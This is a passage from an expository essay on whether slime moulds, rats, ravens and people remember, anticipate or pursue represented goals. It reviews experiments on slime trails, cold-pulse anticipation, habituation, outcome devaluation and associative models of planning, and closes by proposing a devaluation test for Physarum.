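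In *Traces of thinking* (2025), the philosopher Ric Sims objects that a trace can guide behaviour without being anyone's memory. A memory normally belongs to whoever had the experience. Suppose two plasmodia, X and Y, share a dish. X's trail affects Y exactly as it affects X, and neither can tell whose trail it has met. An observer who had watched the whole time could say which plasmodium left which trail, but that information would be in the observer's memory.

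The experiments support this part of the objection. The coated arm of the Y-shaped track and the coated dishes had slime from other plasmodia of the same laboratory stock, and the test plasmodia responded to it although they had not been on those surfaces before.

Sims and Kiverstein had anticipated the problem. They hold that when one plasmodium uses another's trail, the memory belongs to both jointly. Ric Sims finds this unconvincing, because whether two plasmodia form a unit would then depend on whether one happens to cross the other's path. The two may well be competing for the same food. In his later essay, Matthew Sims says instead that the memory belongs to the plasmodium that uses the trail, and that a trail becomes a memory only when it is used. This settles whose memory it is, but it separates memory from the experience of the organism that has it. He accepts that many psychologists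 would reject this.

Ric Sims would drop the word "memory" and call the trail a sign that coordinates foraging. He compares it to the way termites build a mound. They drop pellets of soil marked with a scent, and the scent prompts other termites to drop theirs nearby, so the mound rises without any termite having a plan of it. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, meaning that the traces of earlier actions guide later ones. *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012), a Man Without Qualities blog post, had already interpreted the trap experiment this way. Sims still counts the trail as part of a cognitive system, but not as something the slime mould remembers.

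Much of this dispute depends on the definition of memory. Reid defines it as the means by which information is stored and retrieved, which covers a computer's disk as well as a brain, so the trail easily qualifies. If a memory must come from the experience of the organism that uses it, a plasmodium's own trail could qualify but another's could not. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* avoids the issue by calling the slime a "self-produced cue". With the tubes, it is clearer whose memory it would be, since they are part of the body that found the food.

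### What the trail and the tubes record

The trail shows where a slime mould has been and carries some information about which slime mould it was and what state it was in. According to Reid, plasmodia avoid ground explored by starved or stressed members of the same culture but are attracted to ground explored by well-fed ones. They also avoid the slime of another species, *Didymium bahiense*, unless the only alternative is slime from their own culture.

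A plasmodium leaves slime wherever it crawls, whether or not it finds food, so the presence of slime alone does not show where the plasmodium has eaten. The trail also does not give the direction of a distant place. The desert ant *Cataglyphis*, by contrast, tracks its steps and the angles of its turns as it forages, and combines them into a continuously updated direction and distance to its nest. It can then go straight home over ground it has never crossed.

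The tubes record roughly where the plasmodium met food, which the slime trail does not do reliably, but they do not record places it searched without finding any. The record also lasts only as long as the tubes. An idle network loses its thin tubes first, so the thick ones that formed around food last longest, but a plasmodium that moves away eventually withdraws those too and leaves its slime behind.

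A tube also has only one average width at a time, and different histories can produce the same width, so you can't tell from the width alone what happened. A large meal farther away might widen a tube as much as a small one nearby, and a later meal elsewhere could undo the change.

The trail and the tubes are both traces of past events, whether or not they count as representations. Before a plasmodium in the trap first turns back, the way out has no slime or tubes on it, so neither the trail nor the tubes can record the detour until the plasmodium has begun to make it.

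## Slowing down before an expected cold spell

Besides its slime trail and thickened tubes, a plasmodium may keep a trace of when things happened to it. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) exposed plasmodia to three short spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals and then kept the air warm and damp. About half of the plasmodia slowed down when the fourth spell would have come.

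### Three pulses, then none

The researchers cut the tip off an advancing plasmodium and put it in a lane half a centimetre wide and 28 cm long. The lane was in a dark incubator at 26°C and 90% humidity, and an infrared camera recorded the position of the tip every ten minutes. After a few hours of steady crawling, they lowered the temperature to 23°C and the humidity to 60% for ten minutes. They did this three times, at a fixed interval of between 30 and 90 minutes. (For intervals of 30 and 40 minutes they used a weaker pulse, which lowered the humidity to 70% and left the temperature alone.)

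Of 43 plasmodia that were given hourly pulses, at least 95% slowed at each pulse, and 53% slowed when the fourth was due but did not come. The group's average speed also dropped significantly at that point. The researchers compared them with 39 plasmodia that had not had the regular pulses.

Across all seven intervals they tested 286 plasmodia, including 121 at 60 minutes. Of those 121, 40% never slowed on schedule, 30% did so once, 20% twice and 10% three times. A roughly similar proportion responded at the other intervals. A slowdown counted only if the speed was lowest at exactly the expected reading and did not waver on the way.

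The rhythm disappeared after a few missed pulses. Saigusa and colleagues then gave a single pulse, hours after the first three, and some plasmodia slowed again about an hour later. This happened in 63% of plasmodia when the single pulse came 420 minutes into the recording and in 33% when it came at 600 minutes. Two of the five pulse times they tested fell halfway between beats of the old hourly schedule, and about 40% of plasmodia still slowed an hour after the new pulse. So the plasmodia retained the length of the interval, and the new pulse determined when it started.

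One pulse contains no information about an interval, so this looks like recall. But it happened only with the 60-minute interval, not with 40 or 80 minutes, so Saigusa and colleagues leave open whether *Physarum* can recall a rhythm at all.

### Many oscillators and one push

Their explanation does not require anything in the cell to count minutes. Many processes in a plasmodium rise and fall rhythmically, with periods from a second to a day. The model treats them as a large population of oscillators, each going round its own cycle at its own rate. The position of an oscillator in its cycle, θ, runs from 0 to 1. Near 0 the oscillator speeds the cell up, and near ½ it slows the cell down. The position changes according to

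dθ/dt = ω + εH(t) sin(2πθ) + ξ

where ω is the oscillator's natural frequency, ε is the strength of the push from a cold pulse, and ξ is a little random noise. H is 1 during a pulse and 0 otherwise. The sine is positive in the first half of the cycle and negative in the second, so a pulse pushes every oscillator towards ½, the slow point.

Before the first pulse, the oscillators are spread around their cycles, so their effects cancel out. To see how regular pulses change this, suppose that each pulse instantly shifts an oscillator by 0.1 × sin(2πθ) of a cycle. An oscillator with a period of 60 minutes is 15 minutes short of its slow point when the first pulse arrives, and the pulse moves it 6 minutes closer, leaving it 9 minutes away. An hour later it is at the same place in its cycle, and the second pulse leaves it about 4 minutes away. After the third it is less than 2 minutes away. Another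 oscillator that began 15 minutes past the slow point gets just as close from the other side, so the two started half an hour apart and are now about 3 minutes apart.

An oscillator with a period of 40 minutes completes one and a half cycles between hourly pulses. If the first pulse moves it forward by 4 minutes, the second catches it in the opposite half of its cycle and moves it back by about 3. Hourly pulses therefore gather the 60-minute oscillators together and leave the 40-minute ones scattered. (They also gather those with a period of 30 minutes, which complete exactly two cycles an hour.)

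The rhythm fades because oscillators with periods close to an hour join in too. For example, three groups with periods of 54, 60 and 66 minutes might all be at their slow point when the last pulse comes. They next reach it close enough together to slow the cell. By the third missed pulse, they reach it after 162, 180 and 198 minutes, so the dip is spread over more than half an hour. The cell then crawls at a steady speed, like one that never had any pulses, but its inner state is different because the members of each group are still in step with one another. A single later pulse pushes whole groups back towards the slow point, and the hourly dip returns.

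The simulation used 441 frequencies with 1,000 oscillators at each. The oscillators do not affect one another, so only the shared pulse synchronizes them. The noise isn't needed to produce the dips, but it eventually erases the pattern, as happens in the real organism.

The model does not explain why the rhythm returned only at an interval of an hour, since nothing in it favours that interval. It also assumes an almost continuous range of frequencies, and nobody has shown which oscillations in the cell do the timing. Reid calls timing by internal oscillations possible but untested. In *On coupled oscillator dynamics and incident behaviour patterns in slime mould*, Mayne, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that regular exposure to ultraviolet light temporarily overrode the normal rhythm of streaming in *Physarum*. They suggest that the light changes local concentrations of molecules that regulate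 the cell's chemistry. Their computer model, which contained only mechanical interactions, produced travelling waves but no anticipation.

Another type of model also reproduces the anticipation, using a memristor as the threshold model of maze-solving does. So the slowing alone can't show which mechanism the cell uses.

### A test with another amoeba

Eighteen years later, no other laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the cold-pulse experiment on *Physarum*. The closest experiment used a different species, *Amoeba proteus*, which is smaller and faster than *Physarum* and has no tubes or rhythmic contractions. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) exposed 21 cells to four flashes of blue light, each lasting 10 or 20 seconds, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness in between.

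The median speed of the fluid inside the cells fell by 59% to 68% during the flashes. When the fifth flash was due, the light stayed off, but the median speed still fell by 30%. At the second and third missed flashes, the group as a whole did not slow.

Mueller and colleagues also counted the cells that slowed by more than 20%. At the first missed flash, 19 of the 21 did. Six slowed at all three missed flashes, which they take to mean that about a third of the cells kept the rhythm for several minutes. The first count is convincing, but the second is much less so. By the same test, five cells slowed during one stretch of film taken before any flashes and eight during another, as many as slowed at the second missed flash.

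Slowing was about equally common with all the dark periods, which counts against the possibility that cells always slowed a fixed time after a flash and only appeared to expect the next one. However, only four to eight cells experienced each dark period, too few for a statistical comparison. The experiment gives some support for anticipation in single cells, over one missed flash, but it can't confirm the result in *Physarum* or its explanation.

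### Getting used to quinine

The evidence for habituation, a simpler kind of learning, is stronger. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, tested it by making plasmodia cross a 13 mm bridge of agar gel once a day to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for 140 plasmodia and caffeine for 70, while another 200 crossed plain agar. Both substances are bitter and repel *Physarum*, but the concentrations were too low to harm it.

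On the first day, plasmodia entered a plain bridge after about an hour and took another hour to cross. Those facing quinine entered after two and a half hours and then took four hours to cross, in a thin strand that touched little of the surface. Those facing caffeine took almost five hours to enter but then crossed at the normal speed.

Over five days of training these responses weakened. On the sixth day, when the plasmodia met the same substance again, they crossed in a broad front like those on plain agar. The quinine group was about twice as fast as on the first day, but still a little slower than plasmodia on plain bridges. The caffeine group still waited longer to enter.

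Several other things could have produced this change, and the experiment dealt with most of them:

- *Practice or age.* Plasmodia that had crossed plain bridges for five days and then met quinine or caffeine for the first time showed the full aversion, so getting used to bridges was not enough.
- *Fatigue.* In an animal that pulls back when touched, tired muscles can look like habituation. Here a tired cell should have crossed more slowly, not faster.
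- *A general loss of sensitivity.* When the researchers swapped the substances on the sixth day, plasmodia used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as newcomers did, and the reverse.
- *Lasting damage.* After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as it had on the first day. The caffeine group recovered only partly.

The controls rule out sensory adaptation as a general dulling, but the swap does not rule out a narrower form confined to whatever detects quinine. Boisseau and colleagues think the change probably happens in the cell's primary sensors rather than at a more central stage.

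A second laboratory has confirmed the basic result. Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, used a weaker quinine solution and found that plasmodia covered more of the bridge each day. Their tubes also changed from a branching tree to a mesh. Cutting this network before the fifth crossing and letting it heal reduced the habituation. The cut does not seem to have simply slowed the cell down. In examples from one day of the experiment, a cut plasmodium took 185 minutes to cross on quinine and an intact one took 130, but on plain agar a cut one took 85 minutes and an intact one took 105.

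### Passing it on by fusion

Two plasmodia from the same culture can merge into one. Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, let habituated and unhabituated plasmodia fuse and then tested them on the bridge. The front that crossed was as likely to grow from the side that had never been exposed to the repellent as from the habituated side. Habituation transferred even when habituated plasmodia were a minority of those that fused, but only if the fusion had lasted long enough.

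Vogel and Dussutour describe this as one slime mould acquiring another's learned behaviour. Reid objects that after fusion there is only one slime mould, whose fluid has mixed thoroughly. On that view, the experiment shows the change spreading through one body rather than passing between individuals.

The repellent itself may store the habituation. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) looked for what stores it, using salt this time. Reid reports evidence that the cell takes up large amounts of salt and distributes it through its fluid, as a "circulating memory". This would explain why habituation spreads after fusion. But a year later, Smith-Ferguson and colleagues found that repeated exposure to salt made plasmodia avoid it more. They suggest that more salt had built up in their plasmodia because they were exposed repeatedly,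 while those in the 2019 study had a single long exposure.

A new model shows how little a cell would have to store. In Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, the speed of the plasmodium is

speed = γ(p_r − p_f)

where p_r is the fluid pressure at the rear, which drives the cell forwards, p_f is the pressure at the front, which holds it back, and γ is a constant. Quinine raises the pressure at the front by way of an unidentified chemical, and some of this chemical spreads to the rear. Once the cell has left the quinine, the difference between front and rear returns to normal quickly. With the fitted values, the disturbance halves about every 1.3 hours. The excess that front and rear share takes 31 hours to halve.

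By the next day, both pressures are still high but the difference between them is normal, and the cell crosses a plain bridge at its usual speed. In the model, the chemical is assumed to break down faster at the front when the cell is on a quinine bridge, so the leftover excess disappears there sooner than at the rear, which partly offsets the slowing. After two days without quinine, only about a third of the excess remains, and the aversion returns.

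Nishi and colleagues fitted the model to the crossing times that Boisseau and colleagues had measured, so the match is not an independent test. The model also has only one kind of repellent, so the leftover pressure should reduce the response to caffeine as well as to quinine, which did not happen. Still, two pressures that settle at different rates are enough to reproduce both the decline and the recovery.

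### Learned in a lifetime or over generations

Boisseau and colleagues distinguish learning of this kind from cases in which bacteria predict a change in their surroundings. Some researchers call these cases learning too, but others call them adaptation, because in most of the experiments the response evolved over many generations and no single cell acquired it.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the standard example. When it enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings become warmer, and later, in the gut, oxygen becomes scarce. Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008) found that warmth alone makes the bacterium turn down genes for living with oxygen, before the oxygen has gone. The link weakened when they bred the bacteria in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen. *E. coli* also meets lactose before maltose in the gut, and Mitchell and colleagues (2009) found that lactose partly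 switches on the genes for using maltose.

A bacterium that has never been in a gut still responds to warmth in this way, because the order of events in its ancestors' lives shaped its genes. It would respond even if the drop in oxygen never came, and it would not learn to stop during its lifetime. A plasmodium in the cold-pulse experiment, by contrast, slowed at an interval that the experimenters had chosen a few hours earlier. Changing the interval changed the timing of the response, so the timing depended on events in the plasmodium's own lifetime.

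Whatever lets the cell pick up such an interval must still have evolved. Saigusa and colleagues acknowledge that changes recurring every 30 to 90 minutes are uncommon in nature, but argue that the ability to anticipate them points to a general capacity for learning rhythms, including ones the organism has never met. The rarity of such changes also fits another explanation. If any collection of oscillators falls into step with regular pushes, the slowing could be a side effect of having rhythms at all, and natural selection need never have favoured it as a way to predict cold.

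### Does the rhythm stand for the cold?

In *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, Cheng (2022) describes three basic units of action that help with this. Cheng studies animal navigation, and first asked what maps and directions animals have in their heads, then turned to how they move.

A *reflex* is a fixed response to a certain kind of stimulus. When your head turns left, your eyes turn right. The eye movement does not alter the inner-ear signal that caused it. A *servomechanism* acts to reduce an error, and its action changes the signal that drives it. If a striped drum rotates around an insect, the insect turns with it, which reduces the apparent movement of the stripes that made it turn. An *oscillator* generates a repeated action internally, without needing a stimulus each time.

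Cheng argues that organisms from bacteria to sea turtles move using oscillators, which servomechanisms adjust. A turtle's flippers beat rhythmically, and the turtle alters the beat when something rolls it off balance. In *Physarum*, the oscillators are the contractions that move its fluid, and changes in these contractions underlie much of its problem-solving.

The oscillators in the cold-pulse model fit only part of this scheme. Each pulse reduces the gap between an oscillator and its slow point, much as a servomechanism reduces an error, and the oscillators then continue by themselves. But slowing down does not change when the next pulse comes. This is not a servomechanism by Cheng's test, because the action has no effect on the signal that drives it.

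Arguably, the rhythm nevertheless represents the cold. The cold pulses set its period to match the interval between them, and the cell slows in time with it. The rhythm can also be wrong, as when the cell slows at the time a fourth cold spell is due but none comes.

However, the cell would also have to use the rhythm because it stands for the cold, as a thermostat uses its set-point. In the oscillator model, the oscillators drive the crawling directly, and the cell slows when enough of them reach their slow point together. Nothing compares the rhythm with anything or consults it to decide whether to slow. Similarly, a child's swing that someone has pushed every three seconds keeps swinging at about that interval after the pushing stops, but its motion doesn't stand for the next push.

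Evidence that slowing early protects the cell would strengthen the case, because the match between the rhythm and the cold would then help explain why the cell has such a response. Saigusa and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the pulses could seriously damage plasmodia weighing less than 5 mg. One could train small plasmodia with mild pulses, then give some a harsh pulse on schedule and others a harsh pulse off schedule. If those hit on schedule survived more often, the timing would be helping them survive; if not, the slowing would look more like the swing.

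Cheng still thinks that the study of cognition needs representations, but that a focus on what animals represent, and on whether they succeed, led researchers to overlook how animals move. Even if the rhythm represents the next cold spell, nothing in the model represents any alternative to slowing down, so the cell could anticipate the cold without planning for it in the representational sense.

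## Tests for a represented goal in rats and ravens

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it. It might also press because pressing in that cage has produced food before, so the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. In the first case the rat has an explicit goal representation, while in the second the food is at most an implicit goal. The presses look the same either way, so psychologists use a test called *outcome devaluation*. They make the food unattractive and check whether the rat immediately presses less, before it has pressed and received that food again.

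### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that arrived whatever they did. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the method in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. After the rats ate the food, an injection of lithium chloride made them ill, and after several such pairings they ate less of the food.

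During the test, pressing the lever produced no food. Otherwise, a rat might have pressed, tasted the spoiled food and stopped, which would only have shown that it could learn from a bad result. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. The control rats had also been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The result was the same in a second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session.

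If the rats had pressed only because the lever triggered the movement, they should have continued as before, since the link between lever and pressing had not changed. The drop in pressing suggests that the rats had an inner state that stood for that particular food, and that the food's current value affected their pressing.

The rats may first need to find out that they no longer like the food. Balleine and Dickinson had found that, after a single pairing of sugar solution with illness, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. In the 2005 experiments, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Eight rats had the injection straight afterwards and eight had it six hours later, too late to link it to the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight afterwards performed the second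 action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again before the test reduced the first action too.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that cues associated with the food affect the last action directly, while the earlier action depends on a value the rat has learned by eating. The earlier action is therefore the better test for a represented goal. The result also shows that a rat can act on an outdated value of its goal.

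### When pressing becomes a habit

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) credits Adams with discovering that moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while overtrained rats keep pressing. Psychologists call the overtrained rats' pressing a habit because the rats press for a food they would no longer eat. One suggested reason is that a rat that presses constantly no longer experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the connection between pressing and food.

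Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of training. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when a reward became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 15 seconds. The faster schedule also gave the rats more food in total, so the experimenters ran a second experiment to separate the effects of reward rate and total food.

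Habits seem harder to induce in people, at least in a laboratory. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that an experiment can also make the opposite error, making goal-directed actions look like habits, if it does not devalue the outcome enough. A participant who still likes the reward has a good reason to keep working for it.

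So a drop in pressing is more informative than no drop. A species also does not simply pass or fail, because the same rat may act on a represented goal in its first week at the lever and out of habit a month later, with no visible change in how it presses.

### A belief and a desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The animal must act because it believes the action causes an outcome, and because it desires that outcome. An experimenter can test for the belief by changing whether the action produces the outcome, and for the desire by changing what the outcome is worth to the animal. The action should then change to fit the new belief or desire.

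Devaluation tests only for the desire. Suppose a light always comes on just before food, and an animal approaches the light. Spoiling the food might make the light less attractive, even if the animal never believed that approaching it brought food. To test for the belief, experimenters need to arrange things so that approaching the light does not bring food, or prevents it.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon in that situation. The pigeon pecked at a small visual signal that had always come before food. The experimenters then arranged for pecking the signal to cancel the food. After a while the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

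The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal in such an experiment might still believe that approaching works. In a similar experiment, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this does not fit the pigeon's cycle. The pigeon got food on the trials when it did *not* peck, and getting food made it start pecking again. If it had believed that pecking produced food, it would have had no reason to start again just then.

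Failing such a test also doesn't show that an animal has no goal. Making rats thirsty changed whether they worked for sugar solution or dry food only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. An experimenter who expected thirst alone to make the solution more attractive, relative to dry food, than it is to a hungry rat would wrongly conclude that rats without this experience had no goal.

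Allen and Bekoff would also give more weight to how an animal lives and how it evolved. Heyes and Dickinson answer that evolution makes behaviour suit an animal's usual surroundings whether or not the animal has beliefs, so the two explanations predict different behaviour only in situations its ancestors did not face. This is a good argument against relying on mazes and food gradients, where approaching what attracts an organism usually works. It also explains why researchers who study animal planning like to use tasks the animal would never meet in the wild.

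### Ravens with tools and tokens

Some of the best-known evidence for planning in birds comes from species that store food. Western scrub jays hid food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast, although the review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) notes that the result did not replicate in Canada jays. Critics suspected that the behaviour reflected a specialised adaptation for storing food rather than a general ability to plan. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath therefore gave five hand-raised ravens two tasks that wild ravens do not perform.

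In one task, ravens learned to use a stone to get food out of an apparatus and had the chance to learn that certain other objects did not work. The next day, they saw the apparatus with food in it but had no stone. The experimenters took the apparatus away, and an hour later the ravens chose from a tray in a different place that held the stone and three of the useless objects. The experimenters brought the apparatus back 15 minutes after that. In the other task, the ravens learned to give a person a token in exchange for food, then chose between the token and three useless objects before the person returned.

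Four ravens did each task. They chose the stone in 50 of 56 trials and the token in 143 of 144 choices, and used most of the objects they chose. When the wait was 17 hours, they still chose and used the right object about 90% of the time.

Kabadayi and Osvath also put a small piece of food on the tray. In earlier trials without a stone or token, the ravens always took this food. When a stone or token was available but they had to wait 15 minutes to use it for a better reward, they took the useful object about 73% of the time and the food otherwise. When they could use the object straight away, they chose it every time.

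Two further results support the claim that the ravens planned. They chose the right object in all eight of their first trials, before the experiment had rewarded any such choice. With four objects on a tray, guessing would produce this result once in 65,536 attempts. How often the ravens chose the stone or token also varied with the wait, which should not have happened if the object had simply become attractive in itself. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the birds valued the object for its relation to a future event.

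### How a stone acquires value

The ravens could have chosen the stone and the token without either planning or guessing, because they had already learned that both led to food. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) simulates the raven experiments with learners that cannot imagine any future event. It does the same for a 2006 study by Mulcahy and Call, in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later.

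The simulated learner stores two kinds of number. The value v of an action says how good it has been to do that thing in response to a particular stimulus. The value w of a stimulus says how good it has been to encounter it. After each action, both change according to what comes next:

change in v = α(u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, w′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning. Including w′ lets value spread backwards from the food to the stimuli that come before it. Animal trainers rely on this when they follow a click with food until the animal will work for the click alone.

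In one chain, a raven sees the stone, takes it, meets the apparatus, uses the stone and gets food. Lind set α to 0.2 and gave the food a value of 6 and every action a starting value of 1. If the stimuli start with no learned value and we ignore Lind's small penalty for acting, taking the stone on the first trial leads to the apparatus, which has no value yet, so the value of taking the stone drops to 1 + 0.2(0 − 1) = 0.8. Using the stone leads to food, so the value of using it rises to 1 + 0.2(6 − 1) = 2. The apparatus now has a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

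On the second trial, taking the stone leads to something worth 1.2, and its value starts to recover.

| Trials completed | Value of using the stone | Value of the apparatus | Value of taking the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4.36 | 4.03 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 5.16 | 4.99 | 3.15 |

Lind assumed that each raven had five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, which lowers the value of taking one from 1 to 0.33. The learner chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^v. With the stone at 3.15 and three useless objects at 0.33, it takes the stone

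e^3.15 / (e^3.15 + 3e^0.33) = 85%

of the time. The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone, as in the last row of the table, and 35 with the token. After 35 trials the value of taking the token is 5.98, and the learner chooses it 99% of the time. If four simulated birds each did both tasks, the chance of eight correct first choices would be about one in two. The ravens' perfect first trials are therefore poor evidence for planning.

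The explanation fails without the learned value of the apparatus. Taking the stone never leads directly to food, so the value of taking it would keep falling, to 0.17 after eight trials, and the learner would choose it slightly less often than chance. Lind makes the same comparison in his full simulation. He suspects that researchers often reject associative explanations because they test only this simplest version.

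### Where the simulation fits and where it doesn't

In response to the argument about waiting, Lind argues that the wait also changed how often a choice led to food. When the ravens had to wait, they first chose the object without being able to use it, and only got food after choosing it again later. When they could use it at once, every correct choice could lead to food. The trials without a wait also came last, after the ravens had earned many rewards with the same objects. The simulated birds, like the real ones, did almost perfectly in these trials.

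The simulation matched other results less well. Simulated birds hardly ever took the small piece of food instead of the token, but real ravens did so in 27% of trials. The simulated birds also did worse than the real ones with the stone. Lind suggests that the real ravens had an advantage the simulation left out, because they were raised by people and used to handling objects.

Lind's simulation fits worst for two apes in the 2006 study. They were rewarded for bringing back the right tool without having to use it, and did so in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call had included this task to rule out ordinary conditioning, which they thought should work equally well whether or not the apes used the tool. Lind replies that the connection between the tool and the reward was less clear to the apes, and that the longer gap between picking up the tool and getting the reward would slow learning.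 This explanation is reasonable, but his simulated apes still did better than the real ones, and he grants that it is hard to draw conclusions from two animals.

Lind concludes only that associative learning could account for the results. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, goes a little further and states that the raven experiment does not demonstrate planning. In *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019), Osvath and Kabadayi, who still defend the claim that ravens plan, object that a theory about how animals and people think about time misdescribes their results. They also doubt the theory's division of such thinking into two systems.

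Part of the disagreement is about whether "planning" refers to behaviour or to mental representation. Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures "outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where no inborn tendency helps the animal. Lind points out that his learner meets this definition, although it "cannot simulate different outcomes mentally".

A devaluation test would help here, because Lind's learner would fail the one that Adams and Dickinson's rats passed. The learner updates the value of an action only when it performs the action and experiences the consequences. If the food became worthless to it after eight trials with the stone, the value of taking the stone would stay at 3.15, and it would keep choosing the stone 85% of the time. So one could teach ravens that a stone earns one food and a stick earns another, let them eat their fill of the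 first food, and then offer both tools. A raven that immediately switched to the stick would be doing something this model cannot do. Kabadayi and Osvath rewarded correct choices throughout, but Lind recommends testing without rewards, as devaluation studies do.

Experiments on New Caledonian crows come closer to such a test. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), crows watched an experimenter set up an apparatus and later chose between objects. Three of the four crows changed their choice according to which apparatus they had seen, so a fixed preference for one tool can't explain the results. However, a crow might learn a separate habit for each apparatus, if having seen the apparatus still affects the bird when it reaches the tools. In an earlier experiment by Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool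 Problems*, crows solved tool problems whose stages were out of sight of one another. Vonk (2019), in *Sticks and stones*, offers an associative explanation for that result too.

### Habits that look like plans

Psychologists who study people have met the same problem with a task they designed to separate habits from plans. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced it in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers a chance to win money, and these chances drift slowly.

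Suppose someone chooses A, reaches Y, which happens only 30% of the time, and wins. A simple habit would make them choose A again, because A has just led to a win. A planner would instead switch to B, because the win raises their estimate of Y and B leads to Y more often. If the estimated chance of winning is now 60% at Y and 50% at X, the chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 with A and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 with B. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices were a mixture of the two patterns.

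Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that some habits produce the same pattern of choices as planning. Their simulated learner does not look ahead. It treats the result of the previous trial as part of its present situation, so a recent win at Y can trigger a choice just as the sight of a lever can trigger a press.

For example, suppose that Y gives a reward 80% of the time and X 20% for long stretches, and that the two then swap. A reward at Y then means Y is probably the better screen at the moment. While it is, choosing B leads to a reward 62% of the time and choosing A only 38%. Over many trials the learner forms a habit of choosing B after a reward at Y, and so seems to know which option leads where. Animals often train on such tasks for a long time, which gives such habits time to form.

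A rat's behaviour in its first devaluation test is harder to imitate in this way. A rat that has never pressed the lever while averse to the food has had no chance to learn a habit for that situation. The rat could learn one if the experimenters repeated the test many times with food available, so the first test is the important one.

### A devaluation test for slime moulds

The habituation experiments on *Physarum* don't test whether the cell does anything in order to get a particular food. A devaluation test could, but only with a plasmodium that has already learned to do something to get food it cannot yet detect.

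One could start with a junction of three gel arms that differ in a way the plasmodium can sense but hardly reacts to, perhaps in stiffness. Entering arm 1 would always bring food A, arm 2 food B, and arm 3 nothing. The experimenter would add the food only once the plasmodium was well inside an arm, so that scent couldn't guide its choice. The foods should be equally attractive at the start, and the arms should change places between trials. Each trial should use fresh gel, because the plasmodium might otherwise respond to its own slime.

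After training, the plasmodium would face the junction with no food. If it did not favour arms 1 and 2 over arm 3, the experiment would have to stop without showing anything about goals. This may well happen, because learning to link a neutral cue with food is harder than getting used to quinine.

If it did favour them, the experimenter could cut up one trained plasmodium to supply both groups, since each piece would become a complete plasmodium. One piece would eat its fill of food A and another its fill of food B. This copies a method from *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), in which mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had earned or a different one. Briefly trained mice then pressed less for the flavour they had just drunk. The experimenter would feed a third and a fourth piece in the same two ways, then offer each of them both foods side by side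 to check that a full meal of one food makes it less attractive than the other. Cutting a plasmodium's network can weaken habituation, so the experimenter would also have to test another piece to check that the training had survived.

The first two pieces would then each get one run at the junction without food, and only the first arm that most of the body entered would count. Repeating this with many trained plasmodia could give several results:

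- *Both groups choose arms 1 and 2 equally often.* The cues have acquired a general value, as the stone does in Lind's simulation, and the plasmodium does not use a representation of the food each arm brings. The pieces have just eaten the food, so they have had the chance to register its new value, which rats sometimes lack.
- *Each group avoids the arm for the food it is full of.* Something in the cell connects each arm with its own food, and the food's current value affects the choice. This is the result that rats gave after moderate training.
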